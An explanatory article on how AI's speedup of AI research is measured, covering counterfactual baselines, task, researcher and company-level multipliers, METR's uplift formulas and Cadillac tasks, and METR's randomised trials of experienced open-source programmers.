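# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, against a baseline of humans working without it

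## What a research speedup claims, and why no one can observe it

A research speedup is the ratio between the pace of research that people do with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) and the pace the same people would have reached without it. Such a ratio is called a speedup multiplier. A multiplier of 2x means twice as fast, 1x means no change, and anything below 1x means AI slowed people down. Most interest in these figures concerns AI research itself. Companies that build AI models now use them to write code and run experiments for the next model, so a large speedup would bring the next model sooner, and that model might speed up the work further.

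Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports one such claim. Anthropic polled 130 employees of its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output with its model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without access to any AI models. This 4x multiplier is a ratio of two quantities. The first is what these employees produced in early 2026 with AI, which Anthropic can look up, at least in part, in its records of code and experiments. The second is what they would have produced in the same weeks without AI, and there are no records of this because they had AI during those weeks.

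A claim about a research speedup depends on a counterfactual baseline, meaning how fast the same research would have gone without the AI in question. "Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened under other conditions. People can only estimate this baseline, well or badly, because they can't observe it. Similarly, a commuter who took the train this morning knows how long the trip took but can only estimate how long the drive would have taken in this morning's traffic.

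More detailed records of work done with AI still don't show how long that work would have taken without it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 transcripts of sessions in which seven technical staff at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with a coding agent. The transcripts showed in detail what the staff and the agent did, but not how long an experienced engineer would have needed alone, so the METR researcher who collected them had a language model estimate that time for each task. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x, and all of them depend on the language model's guesses.

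Without AI, people would also have done different work. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, and that the engineer in charge thought a human would have needed four years for them. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. Without Claude, the engineer would most likely have left the errors in the code and done something more urgent. Dividing four years by the actual time would therefore give an enormous multiplier for work that AI added rather than sped up. To try to avoid this problem, the poll of 130 employees covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on regardless.

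### What randomisation can supply

Randomised trials are a good way to estimate the baseline for small, repeatable units of work. METR (2026) describes two trials in which experienced open-source programmers listed the tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or disallowed. No task was done under both conditions, so nobody learned how long any particular task would have taken the other way. But because the assignment was random, the two groups of tasks should be similar in difficulty, apart from chance differences. The average time in the group without AI is therefore an estimate of the average time the other group would have needed without it, which is enough to estimate AI's average effect.

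METR reports its results as changes in the time per task, while most other claims are multipliers. The multiplier is the old time divided by the new time. In the first trial, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the multiplier is 1/1.19, or 0.84x. In the second, which began in August 2025, the programmers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, so the multiplier is 1/0.82, or 1.22x. The confidence intervals convert in the same way, so +2% to +39% becomes roughly 0.98x to 0.72x, and −38% to +9% becomes roughly 1.6x to 0.92x. The difference between the two measures grows with the size of the effect. Halving the time is a speedup of 2x, and cutting it by 80% is 5x. A "100% increase in productivity" also means 2x, so it corresponds to a 50% cut in time, not a 100% cut.

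Random assignment depends on having many units to assign. METR's second trial covered more than 800 tasks but only 57 programmers. METR has considered assigning programmers rather than tasks to work with or without AI, but notes that this design has less power to detect an effect. A study of Anthropic as a whole would have only one unit, and because the company uses AI in 2026, there is no Anthropic without AI to compare it with.

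Splitting an AI company in two and having one half work without AI would not show how fast humans work without it. That half would still use software, data and findings that the other half had produced with AI, and both halves would draw on the same pool of chips. A rival firm is not a usable control group either, because the leading developers all use AI in their own research and also differ in staff, money and computing power. Measuring the speedup for a whole country is harder still, because its laboratories learn from foreign ones and hire from them.

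An observer can compare a whole company's present pace with its past pace. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Both rates are observations, but the earlier one is a historical baseline, which equals the counterfactual baseline only if nothing except AI changed the pace in between. Separating AI's effect from other causes takes a further judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He still wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating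 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Three levels of speedup

Even if we knew exactly how research would have gone without AI, there would be several correct answers to how much AI sped it up, because a multiplier can describe a task, a researcher, or the progress of a whole company or field.

Task speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises the total value of the work one researcher does in a fixed time. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress at a whole company or across the field.

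A hypothetical researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and 20 on reading, meetings and deciding what to try. AI makes her coding five times as fast, a task speedup of 5x, but doesn't speed up the rest. Her old week of work now takes 24 hours, so if she keeps the same mix of work, she gets through it 40/24 times as fast, a researcher uplift of about 1.7x. Her company's progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips, and some of the improvement in AI models comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a rough formula for converting researcher uplift into company progress. If every researcher at the company gained 1.7x, the formula would give a progress multiplier of about 1.2x. The speedup from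 the same tools is therefore 5x, 1.7x or 1.2x, depending on whether it is measured for coding, for the researcher's work as a whole or for the company's progress.

Published estimates also shrink from one level to the next. Greenblatt estimates that if AI were as useful to Anthropic as having its whole staff work four times as fast, AI progress there would be about 1.75 times as fast. Kwa (2026) starts one level lower, from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, who works at METR, assumes that code makes up half of a researcher's job and that AI helps with nothing else. He calculates a researcher uplift of about 2.8x and, using part of Greenblatt's conversion, research and development that is about 1.77 times as fast. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and the amount of useful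 code may well have grown less than eightfold. The estimates would still shrink between levels if the starting figure were smaller.

Statements from inside one company, Anthropic, show a similar spread. The LessWrong discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites two of them. Staff who used Claude Opus 4.6 estimated their own productivity gain at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or 2x. In an interview released on 13 February 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, or about 1.2x. By the autumn, The Indian Express reported, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves on average around 12 times as productive, while the benchmark trend had risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate. Some of these gaps must come from the difference in level, and some may come from people overrating the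 help they get, but the figures alone do not show how much each contributes.

Greenblatt defines researcher uplift through a hypothetical choice. A company can keep using AI, or it can give AI up and have all its employees work X times faster at everything, including meetings. He calls the value of X at which the company would have no preference serial labour acceleration. In the parallel version, the company instead gets X times as many people of the same skill. This is worth much less for the same X, since a bigger staff has to divide up work that one faster person could do in sequence. Asking how much slower last week's work would have been without AI can give a much higher number than either version, because people choose their tasks partly according to what AI does well.

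Some figures written with an "x" measure something other than research speedup. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview sped the program up by about 52x in April 2026, compared with about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a speedup of real training, and it is even further from a measure of how fast the company's research moves.

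### Which "without AI"?

The other half of the comparison is just as loose, because "without AI" can describe several different worlds.

Anthropic's poll used the strictest wording, no access to any AI models. Greenblatt's baseline for the Mythos figures is either no AI assistance or only the systems of 2020, which is much the same in practice. In an earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he set the baseline at the systems publicly available in January 2023. ChatGPT had been out for about two months by then, so its help does not count towards the speedup. Other forecasters have included 2024 tools in their baselines, partly because a recent world is easier to picture than one without AI.

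The choice of baseline can change a multiplier by a large factor. If a task takes 12 hours with no AI, 10 with the tools of 2022, 6 with those of 2024 and 3 with today's, then today's tools give a speedup of 4x, 3.3x or 2x, depending on the baseline. A reader who sees "2x" without the baseline's date cannot tell whether AI has halved the time or cut it to a quarter. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, proposes including the date in the unit and measuring tasks in "2022-unassisted-engineer hours". New measurements are hard to get because engineers are less and less willing to work without AI, and old ones are useful only if the tasks have stayed out of the models' training data.

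A question that only says "without AI" also leaves unclear whether respondents should imagine a team that has just lost its AI tools or one that never had them. A team that just lost them would still have projects, habits and a codebase that developed around those tools, whereas a team that never had them would have hired and planned differently. The first team would probably look slower than the second, at least for a while.

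The problem is deepest when AI helps train other AI. Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, use existing models to generate training material and grade attempts. One reader of Greenblatt's earlier post asked whether a company whose staff worked at double speed, but could not use AI for either purpose, could have built such models on the same budget. Perhaps the method would not have worked at all. If so, the fairly modest model used for generating and grading had already given its developers more than a 2x speedup under Greenblatt's definition, long before anyone would have said that AI was doubling the speed of research.

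Greenblatt answered by narrowing the definition to work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and conceded that this made it less precise. Drafting an analysis for a researcher counts, but the millions of graded attempts in a training run mostly don't, because no company would have paid people to grade them by hand. The same reader then pointed out that the narrower definition would miss an AI that was mediocre at employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing training exercises that progress accelerated sharply. A reply to him proposed adding a second test, whether overall progress was more than 1.5 times as fast, because of AI or perhaps for any reason. That test would catch such an AI, but it measures a whole company, for which there is no control group.

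### Who relies on the figures

These distinctions matter because companies write the multipliers into safety policies and forecasters use them to judge how near full automation of AI research might be. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's researcher uplift in spring 2026 was about 1.55x, and wrote that a true 4x uplift would cut his median estimate of the time until AI automates coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

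Governance researchers want these measurements too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies and governments because the existing data, mostly tests of what models can do, may not reflect how much real research work AI has taken over. The most demanding use of such measurements would be in an agreement between states. Anthropic has argued that a credible international pause in AI development must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A speedup multiplier could serve as the trigger, but governments would first have to agree on the threshold and on what "without AI" means.

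## How the choice of tasks changes the answer

A speedup multiplier compares two times for the same work, but people do different work when they have AI, so someone has to decide which work to time. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would otherwise have skipped 27% of the work they did with Claude. They used Claude for 59% of their work, so roughly a sixth of everything they did was new. Their examples included interactive data dashboards, exploratory projects and small repairs to code that people usually put off. Some programmers in METR's second trial also said they attempted different types of tasks once they had coding agents.

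An observer can therefore time the tasks people did before AI or the tasks they do now. The two sets of tasks give different speedup multipliers for the same people and tools, and both multipliers are correct. Neither directly measures researcher uplift, which is how much more valuable the work has become.

### Three measures of uplift

In a May 2026 note, METR separates three measures of uplift from AI. Its "old tasks" are the tasks a person did in a typical day before AI was available, for example in 2021. Its "new tasks" are those the same person does in a typical day now, including any that don't involve AI. Uplift on old tasks is the time those tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it, and uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI divided by the value of a day's work without it, where the person chooses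 the best mix of tasks in each case.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the formulas. In them, t₀ and t₁ are the hours that one task of a given kind takes without and with AI, x₀ and x₁ are the numbers of such tasks the person does before and after AI arrives, and u is the value of the whole set of tasks. The sign Σ is the sum over all kinds of task.

Uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

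Uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

The formula for value requires a quantity with a natural unit, such as profit, revenue or the number of papers. When people can only say which outcome they prefer, Cunningham and Whitfill instead measure value in hours, by asking by what factor a person's hours would have to increase to reach the same value without AI.

In a simple example from METR, a software engineer works eight hours a day, writing documents and pull requests (code changes submitted for colleagues to review). Without AI, each takes an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

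Her old tasks took eight hours without AI. With AI they would take 4 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 6 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 4 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 12 hours without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. The uplift in value lies between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for documents she doesn't write. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration, her day was worth √(4 × 4) = 4 before AI and is worth √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66 with it, a gain of 41%.

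The measures differ much more when AI helps more. In METR's other example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. With the same value formula, the engineer again does best by spending four hours a day on each kind of task. Without AI she finishes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and with AI she finishes four of each.

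- Her old tasks fall from 8 hours to 4.8, an uplift of +67%.
- The value of her day rises from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, an uplift of +124%.
- Her new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 4 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 24, an uplift of +200%.

A company could truthfully report any of these three figures for the same engineer using the same tool. The highest figure measures how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which is a natural question to ask in a survey.

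### Why the measures come in this order

Uplift on old tasks is a lower bound on uplift in value because people can always keep their old mix of work. In the simple example, AI lets the engineer finish her old day's work in six hours. She could spend the other two hours on more of the same, producing a third more documents and a third more pull requests, which would make her day worth 33% more. She would change the mix only if the new one were worth at least as much.

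The upper bound follows from the choice she made before AI. She could have worked in today's proportions, with two pull requests for each document. Today's output would have taken her 12 hours without AI, so she would have finished two thirds of it in an eight-hour day. She chose to produce four documents and four pull requests instead, so her old day must have been worth at least two thirds of her present one. Her present day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old one.

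Economists have known these bounds for a century from the study of prices. In 1924, the economist Konüs asked how much more a household must spend to keep the same standard of living when prices change. Statisticians can't observe this amount directly, but they can calculate the cost of a fixed basket of goods. *At What Price?* (National Academies, 2002) explains that a cost-of-living index allows for people's tendency to switch to whatever has become relatively cheaper, which a basket index leaves out. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) shows that pricing the old basket generally overstates the rise in the cost of living, and pricing the new basket understates it.

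In METR's setting, the hours a task takes correspond to the price of a good. Uplift rises as these hours fall, so the upper and lower bounds are reversed. The old basket of tasks gives the highest estimate of the hours needed and therefore the lowest estimate of uplift.

Diewert also suggests combining the two bounds by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which should be a good approximation to the true index if the bounds are fairly close together. In both of METR's examples, this mean equals the uplift in value exactly (√(1.33 × 1.5) ≈ 1.41 and √(1.67 × 3) ≈ 2.24) because of METR's square-root formula, which real work may not follow. Averaging +33% and +50% would be fairly safe even if the formula were wrong, but averaging +67% and +200% would depend heavily on it being right.

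### When the order fails

The bounds hold only if people divide their time to get the most value from it and know how much AI speeds up each task. Value must also be proportional to the amount of work done, so that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much.

People often don't know how much AI helps them. METR (2026) notes that the programmers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Suppose that the engineer in the simple example wrongly believes that AI speeds up her work on documents. She spends seven hours on documents and one on pull requests, and finishes seven documents and two pull requests. This work would have taken nine hours without AI, so her uplift on new tasks is 9/8, or about +13%. That is well below the +33% on old tasks, so the order of the two has reversed. By METR's formula the value of her day is √(7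 × 2) ≈ 3.74, which is 6% less than before she had AI, even though AI could have raised it.

Value may also not grow in proportion to output. If the engineer's team can use only four documents and four pull requests a day, she finishes in six hours and has nothing useful to do with the other two. Her uplift on old tasks is still +33%, but her output is worth no more than before. Measuring value in hours only partly solves this problem. The old tasks then give a lower bound on the uplift at her old level of value, while the new tasks give an upper bound on the uplift at her new level. These uplifts are different quantities when value doesn't scale proportionally, so the bounds no longer enclose a single number.

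METR also notes that people may spend time on a tool now because they expect to benefit later, that employers find it hard to give staff the right incentives, and that there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks. Any of these complications could change how people spend their time enough to reverse the order, so timing both lists of tasks doesn't guarantee that the true gain lies between the two results.

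### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount when AI speeds up tasks that people would never have done without it. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares the effect of language models to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. Someone who would have bought the Toyota now drives a better car, but gains less than the difference between the old prices.

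Suppose an engineer can use AI to build a dashboard in one hour, and the dashboard is worth as much to her as two hours of her other work. She has no use for a second one, and AI doesn't help her with anything else. If she builds it, her eight-hour day is worth as much as nine hours without AI, a gain of 12.5%. Her uplift on new tasks depends on how long the dashboard would have taken by hand. If it would have taken 10 hours, the uplift is (7 + 10)/8, or about 2.1x. If it would have taken 100 hours, the uplift is about 13x, and for 1,000 hours it is about 126x. The gain in value is 12.5% in every case, because without AI she would not have spent even 10 hours on the dashboard.

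If AI gradually reduced the time for the dashboard from 100 hours to one, the engineer would gain only from the last step, from two hours to one, because the dashboard is worth two hours of her time. Cunningham and Whitfill express this with a demand curve, which shows how many tasks of one kind a person would do depending on how long each one takes. The gain in value is the area under this curve between the new time per task and the old one. Uplift on new tasks is calculated as if she had wanted today's number of dashboards at every time from 100 hours down to one.

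One of the two economists uses himself as an example. He started building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but Cunningham and Whitfill think his productivity rose only modestly, since he had built almost no apps before. The fact that he had built so few shows only that an app was worth less to him than months of work, so the gain could still have been large. Stronger evidence for a modest gain is that he still didn't think apps were worth the effort just before then, when earlier AI tools had already greatly reduced the work of building them.

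A small amount of work that AI greatly speeds up can dominate a measure of speed. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the speed uplift for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x. Counts of finished code have a similar weakness, because the additional code may be worth less than the rest.

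Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common, and suggest that they partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth stays modest. But they don't measure how common the tasks are, and METR's survey, which asked about value and speed separately, found a smaller gap between the two than METR had expected.

### Adding up task speedups

The choice of tasks also matters when researchers calculate a total speedup from the speedups on single tasks. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory did this for the whole US economy in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). The same method would work for the staff of an AI company, with the same difficulties.

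Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude. For each one, they had Claude estimate how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user took with it. The average time saving was about 80%, which is a task speedup of 5x. They matched the conversations to O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted each task by its share of working time and wages. They concluded that if the whole economy adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

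METR got the 17% figure by restating this result as a total. According to METR, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives about 0.177, or roughly 1.8% a year for ten years.

This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, an economic result which says that, for small improvements, the total gain in an economy is the sum of each part's improvement multiplied by that part's share. Economists extend the theorem to larger improvements by using logarithms, as Tamkin and McCrory did. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that in METR's setting, this amounts to assuming that when a task takes 1% less time, people do about 1% more of it, so its share of their time stays the same. The engineer in METR's simple example behaves exactly this way. Half her time multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.35, which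 corresponds to her 41% gain in value.

Because a fivefold speedup is large, the 17% depends on this assumption. If people kept their old mix of tasks, the 11% of work that AI speeds up would take 2.2% of the old total time, the whole job would take 91.2%, and the gain would be 9.6%. If people moved more of their time to the tasks that AI speeds up, the gain would be above 17%.

How far people shift their time depends on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Cunningham calculates the gain from a fivefold speedup on a task that takes 10% of a person's time. The result depends on this elasticity and on whether the 10% was measured before or after the person had AI.

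| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix of tasks) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 (constant time shares) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

With an elasticity of 2, people spend more of their time on the task that AI speeds up. If that task takes 10% of their time with AI, it took only about 2% before, so speeding it up gained them little. A company that used the 10% from its current records as the share before AI would report a gain of 40%, when the true gain was 8.7%.

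Tamkin and McCrory weighted tasks by their shares before AI, so METR would normally expect their estimate to be too low. METR nevertheless thinks it is probably too high, because each O*NET task is a group of many different tasks, such as preparing memos, invoices and reports. Claude may well write a memo from supplied material five times as fast, but the same group includes documents that it helps with much less. People tend to bring Claude the work it does best, and as they learn what that is, they do more of it. The conversations therefore show a high speedup for the tasks people chose, but Tamkin and McCrory applied it to everything in the group.

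The size of the error depends on how much of the old work resembled the conversations. If only half of it did and AI did not help with the rest, the relevant share would fall from 11% to 5.5%, and the gain from 17% to about 9%. METR points out that with enough shifting inside the groups, a very high observed speedup is compatible with almost no gain in value. METR hasn't measured how much shifting occurs, so its argument is a reason to doubt the 17% but doesn't provide a better estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that people probably choose tasks where they expect Claude to be useful, and that its estimates leave out time spent checking Claude's work after the conversation.

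*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) revised the estimate using a sample of one million conversations. Allowing for tasks at which Claude failed reduced the extra growth from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year. Without that allowance, the estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 points with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 within each occupation, and 2.2 to 2.6 points with an elasticity of 1.5. The report still used a single speedup for each O*NET task, so METR's objection applies to all of these figures.

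The revised estimate also depends heavily on which tasks count as sped up by AI. Appel and colleagues included only tasks that appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Including tasks with as few as 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points.

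## Randomised trials, and the loss of a control group that works without AI

METR ran two randomised trials to estimate task speedup. Programmers listed their tasks, and a random draw then decided which ones they could do with AI. Listing the tasks first is meant to stop AI from changing which work METR times. METR ran the first trial in early 2025. When it ran the second a few months later, many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR concluded that its new estimates were unreliable.

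### METR's trial of February to June 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. The participants were 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use or propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker told McKenzie, in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, that the participants ranked on average about third among the hundreds or thousands of contributors to their project.

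METR paid them $150 an hour. It chose hourly pay because a bonus for each finished task might have led them to split tasks up or lower their standards. Every task went through the same steps:

1. The programmer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and where possible broke up anything that would take more than two hours.
2. The programmer forecast how long each task would take with AI and how long it would take without it.
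3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task.
4. The programmer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for another contributor to review.
5. The programmer reported the time spent before and after the review.

For tasks with AI, programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models available at the time. METR paid for Cursor and gave each programmer a 30-minute training call on how to use it. For tasks without AI, programmers could not use any generative AI, including language-model autocomplete. They could still use their search engines, some of which use AI in the background.

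The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In a sample of screen recordings that Becker and colleagues checked, programmers prompted no AI model in about 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and used AI in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Both behaviours make the two groups of tasks more alike, so they would shrink the measured effect slightly.

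The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts who had read a description of the trial predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning specialists.

The 19% comes from a statistical model and not from a plain comparison of averages. The programmers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, and the average time was 34% longer with AI. But the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The programmers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

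log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The constants α, β and δ come from fitting the model to the data. Because the model uses the logarithms of the times, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it, which came to 1.19. The forecasts can't bias this ratio, because the programmers made them before the coin flip.

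The result held up under several checks. The slowdown was 25% when measured from screen recordings and 24% when measured from the programmers' own reports for the same tasks. About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so Becker and colleagues estimated their review times. Under extreme assumptions in each direction, the slowdown was 14% or 23%.

### Why AI may have slowed these programmers down

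Nobody had to use AI in this trial. A programmer who knew how AI affected each task and cared only about speed would have used it only where it helped, so being allowed to use it could not have slowed the work. The slowdown means the programmers misjudged AI's effect or wanted something other than speed.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. One of the five is misjudgement, because people who think a tool is saving them time will keep using it when it isn't. The other four are that the programmers already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI's suggestions were often not good enough, and the models lacked knowledge that the programmers had never written down.

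The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. In the recordings METR labelled in detail, they spent about 9% of their time with AI on reviewing and correcting its output and about 4% on waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but a larger share prompting, reviewing and sitting idle. The slowdown was also larger on tasks they rated as familiar. These comparisons split a small dataset into smaller groups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

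The programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. One told METR that he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the changes and did the work himself. Another said of specialised code that one person maintains, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". A third explained that the model lacked information about an odd case in the project's data that made a particular line of code necessary. But a programmer who was new to Git hooks (small scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had saved him three hours.

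Some programmers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Programmers also wrote more lines of code per task with AI, which might mean they did more than the task required, but the difference could be due to chance.

### How far the result extends

The trial gets most of its statistical power from its 246 tasks, but tasks by the same person are not fully independent, and a sample of only 16 people could be unrepresentative. To allow for this, Becker and colleagues also tried resampling the programmers as well as their tasks, which gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval begins at +2%, so it wouldn't need to widen much to include no effect. Becker conceded to McKenzie that "this experiment isn't so large", and for that reason preferred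 to call people's reports of their own speedup unreliable rather than always too high. The trial is much stronger evidence against the 24% saving that these programmers expected than for the claim that AI slowed them down.

Lack of practice is another possible explanation. Almost all of the programmers had used chat assistants before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found about the same slowdown for those who had used it and those who hadn't, and leaving out each programmer's first eight tasks with AI changed little. They saw a speedup of about 25% beyond 50 hours of practice with Cursor, but only one programmer had that much. After the paper appeared, a second programmer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had started the trial with more than 100 hours of practice. Adding his tasks brings the gain down to about zero. Two programmers are too few to show whether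 long practice helps. Even a clear gain would be hard to interpret, because people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it, which would raise their speedup multiplier by making the baseline slower.

The trial also does not cover most programming. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that they expected better models to help even the programmers in the trial. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the result was relevant but no reason to call AI useless. Nate Rush, a lead author, told Davison that the trial measured only time, one aspect of productivity.

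The trial's main limitation as a measure of AI research is the kind of work it covered. Some participants came from machine-learning projects such as scikit-learn and Transformers, which researchers use to train and run models. But a library maintained for thousands of users has to meet a higher standard of code than a one-off experiment. The trial also left out choosing what to test and interpreting the results. AI may have helped researchers more than it helped these maintainers, or helped with a smaller part of the researchers' job, so 0.84x can't be used as an estimate of a laboratory's speedup.

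### Earlier trials that found gains

Before 2025, randomised trials had mostly found that AI made programmers faster. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a very basic HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers. Becker and colleagues report that those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, were 56% faster. By this they mean 56% less time, a speedup of about 2.3x. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes the same result as a 55.8% increase in productivity, which would be a speedup of only 1.56x.

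Google ran a trial with more realistic work. Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?* reports that 96 Google engineers did one complex task inside the company's own systems, either with three AI features or without them. Those with AI took about 21% less time, a speedup of roughly 1.27x.

Cui and colleagues randomly gave some of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company access to a coding assistant for their everyday work. Those with access completed 26% more tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* reports that the gain differed between companies, with weekly pull requests rising 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports that the study has since been published in *Management Science*, and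 that Cui and colleagues acknowledge statistical uncertainty in the combined 26% figure.

These results don't contradict METR's, because the people and the tasks were different. A small server written from scratch needs no knowledge of an existing project, and models had probably seen many similar programs in training. In the trial by Cui and colleagues, the gains went mainly to junior staff. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that senior programmers who knew their code showed little or no speedup, and METR's participants all fit that description. Cui and colleagues also counted pull requests, and a programmer can submit more by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having programmers define each task before the coin flip.

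Even inexperienced engineers may not work faster with AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What a Two-Minute Speed Gain Costs Developers in Learning* describes a trial in which 52 mostly junior engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Averaging the results of these trials would make little sense, because the trials measured different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 indicators of productivity in the research on AI coding assistants, while a single study typically used about five.

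### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task from a short instruction. Ten programmers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and newer projects (METR, 2026). They submitted more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The procedure was the same, but METR now paid $50 an hour.

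The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%), a speedup of 1.04x. Both intervals include zero.

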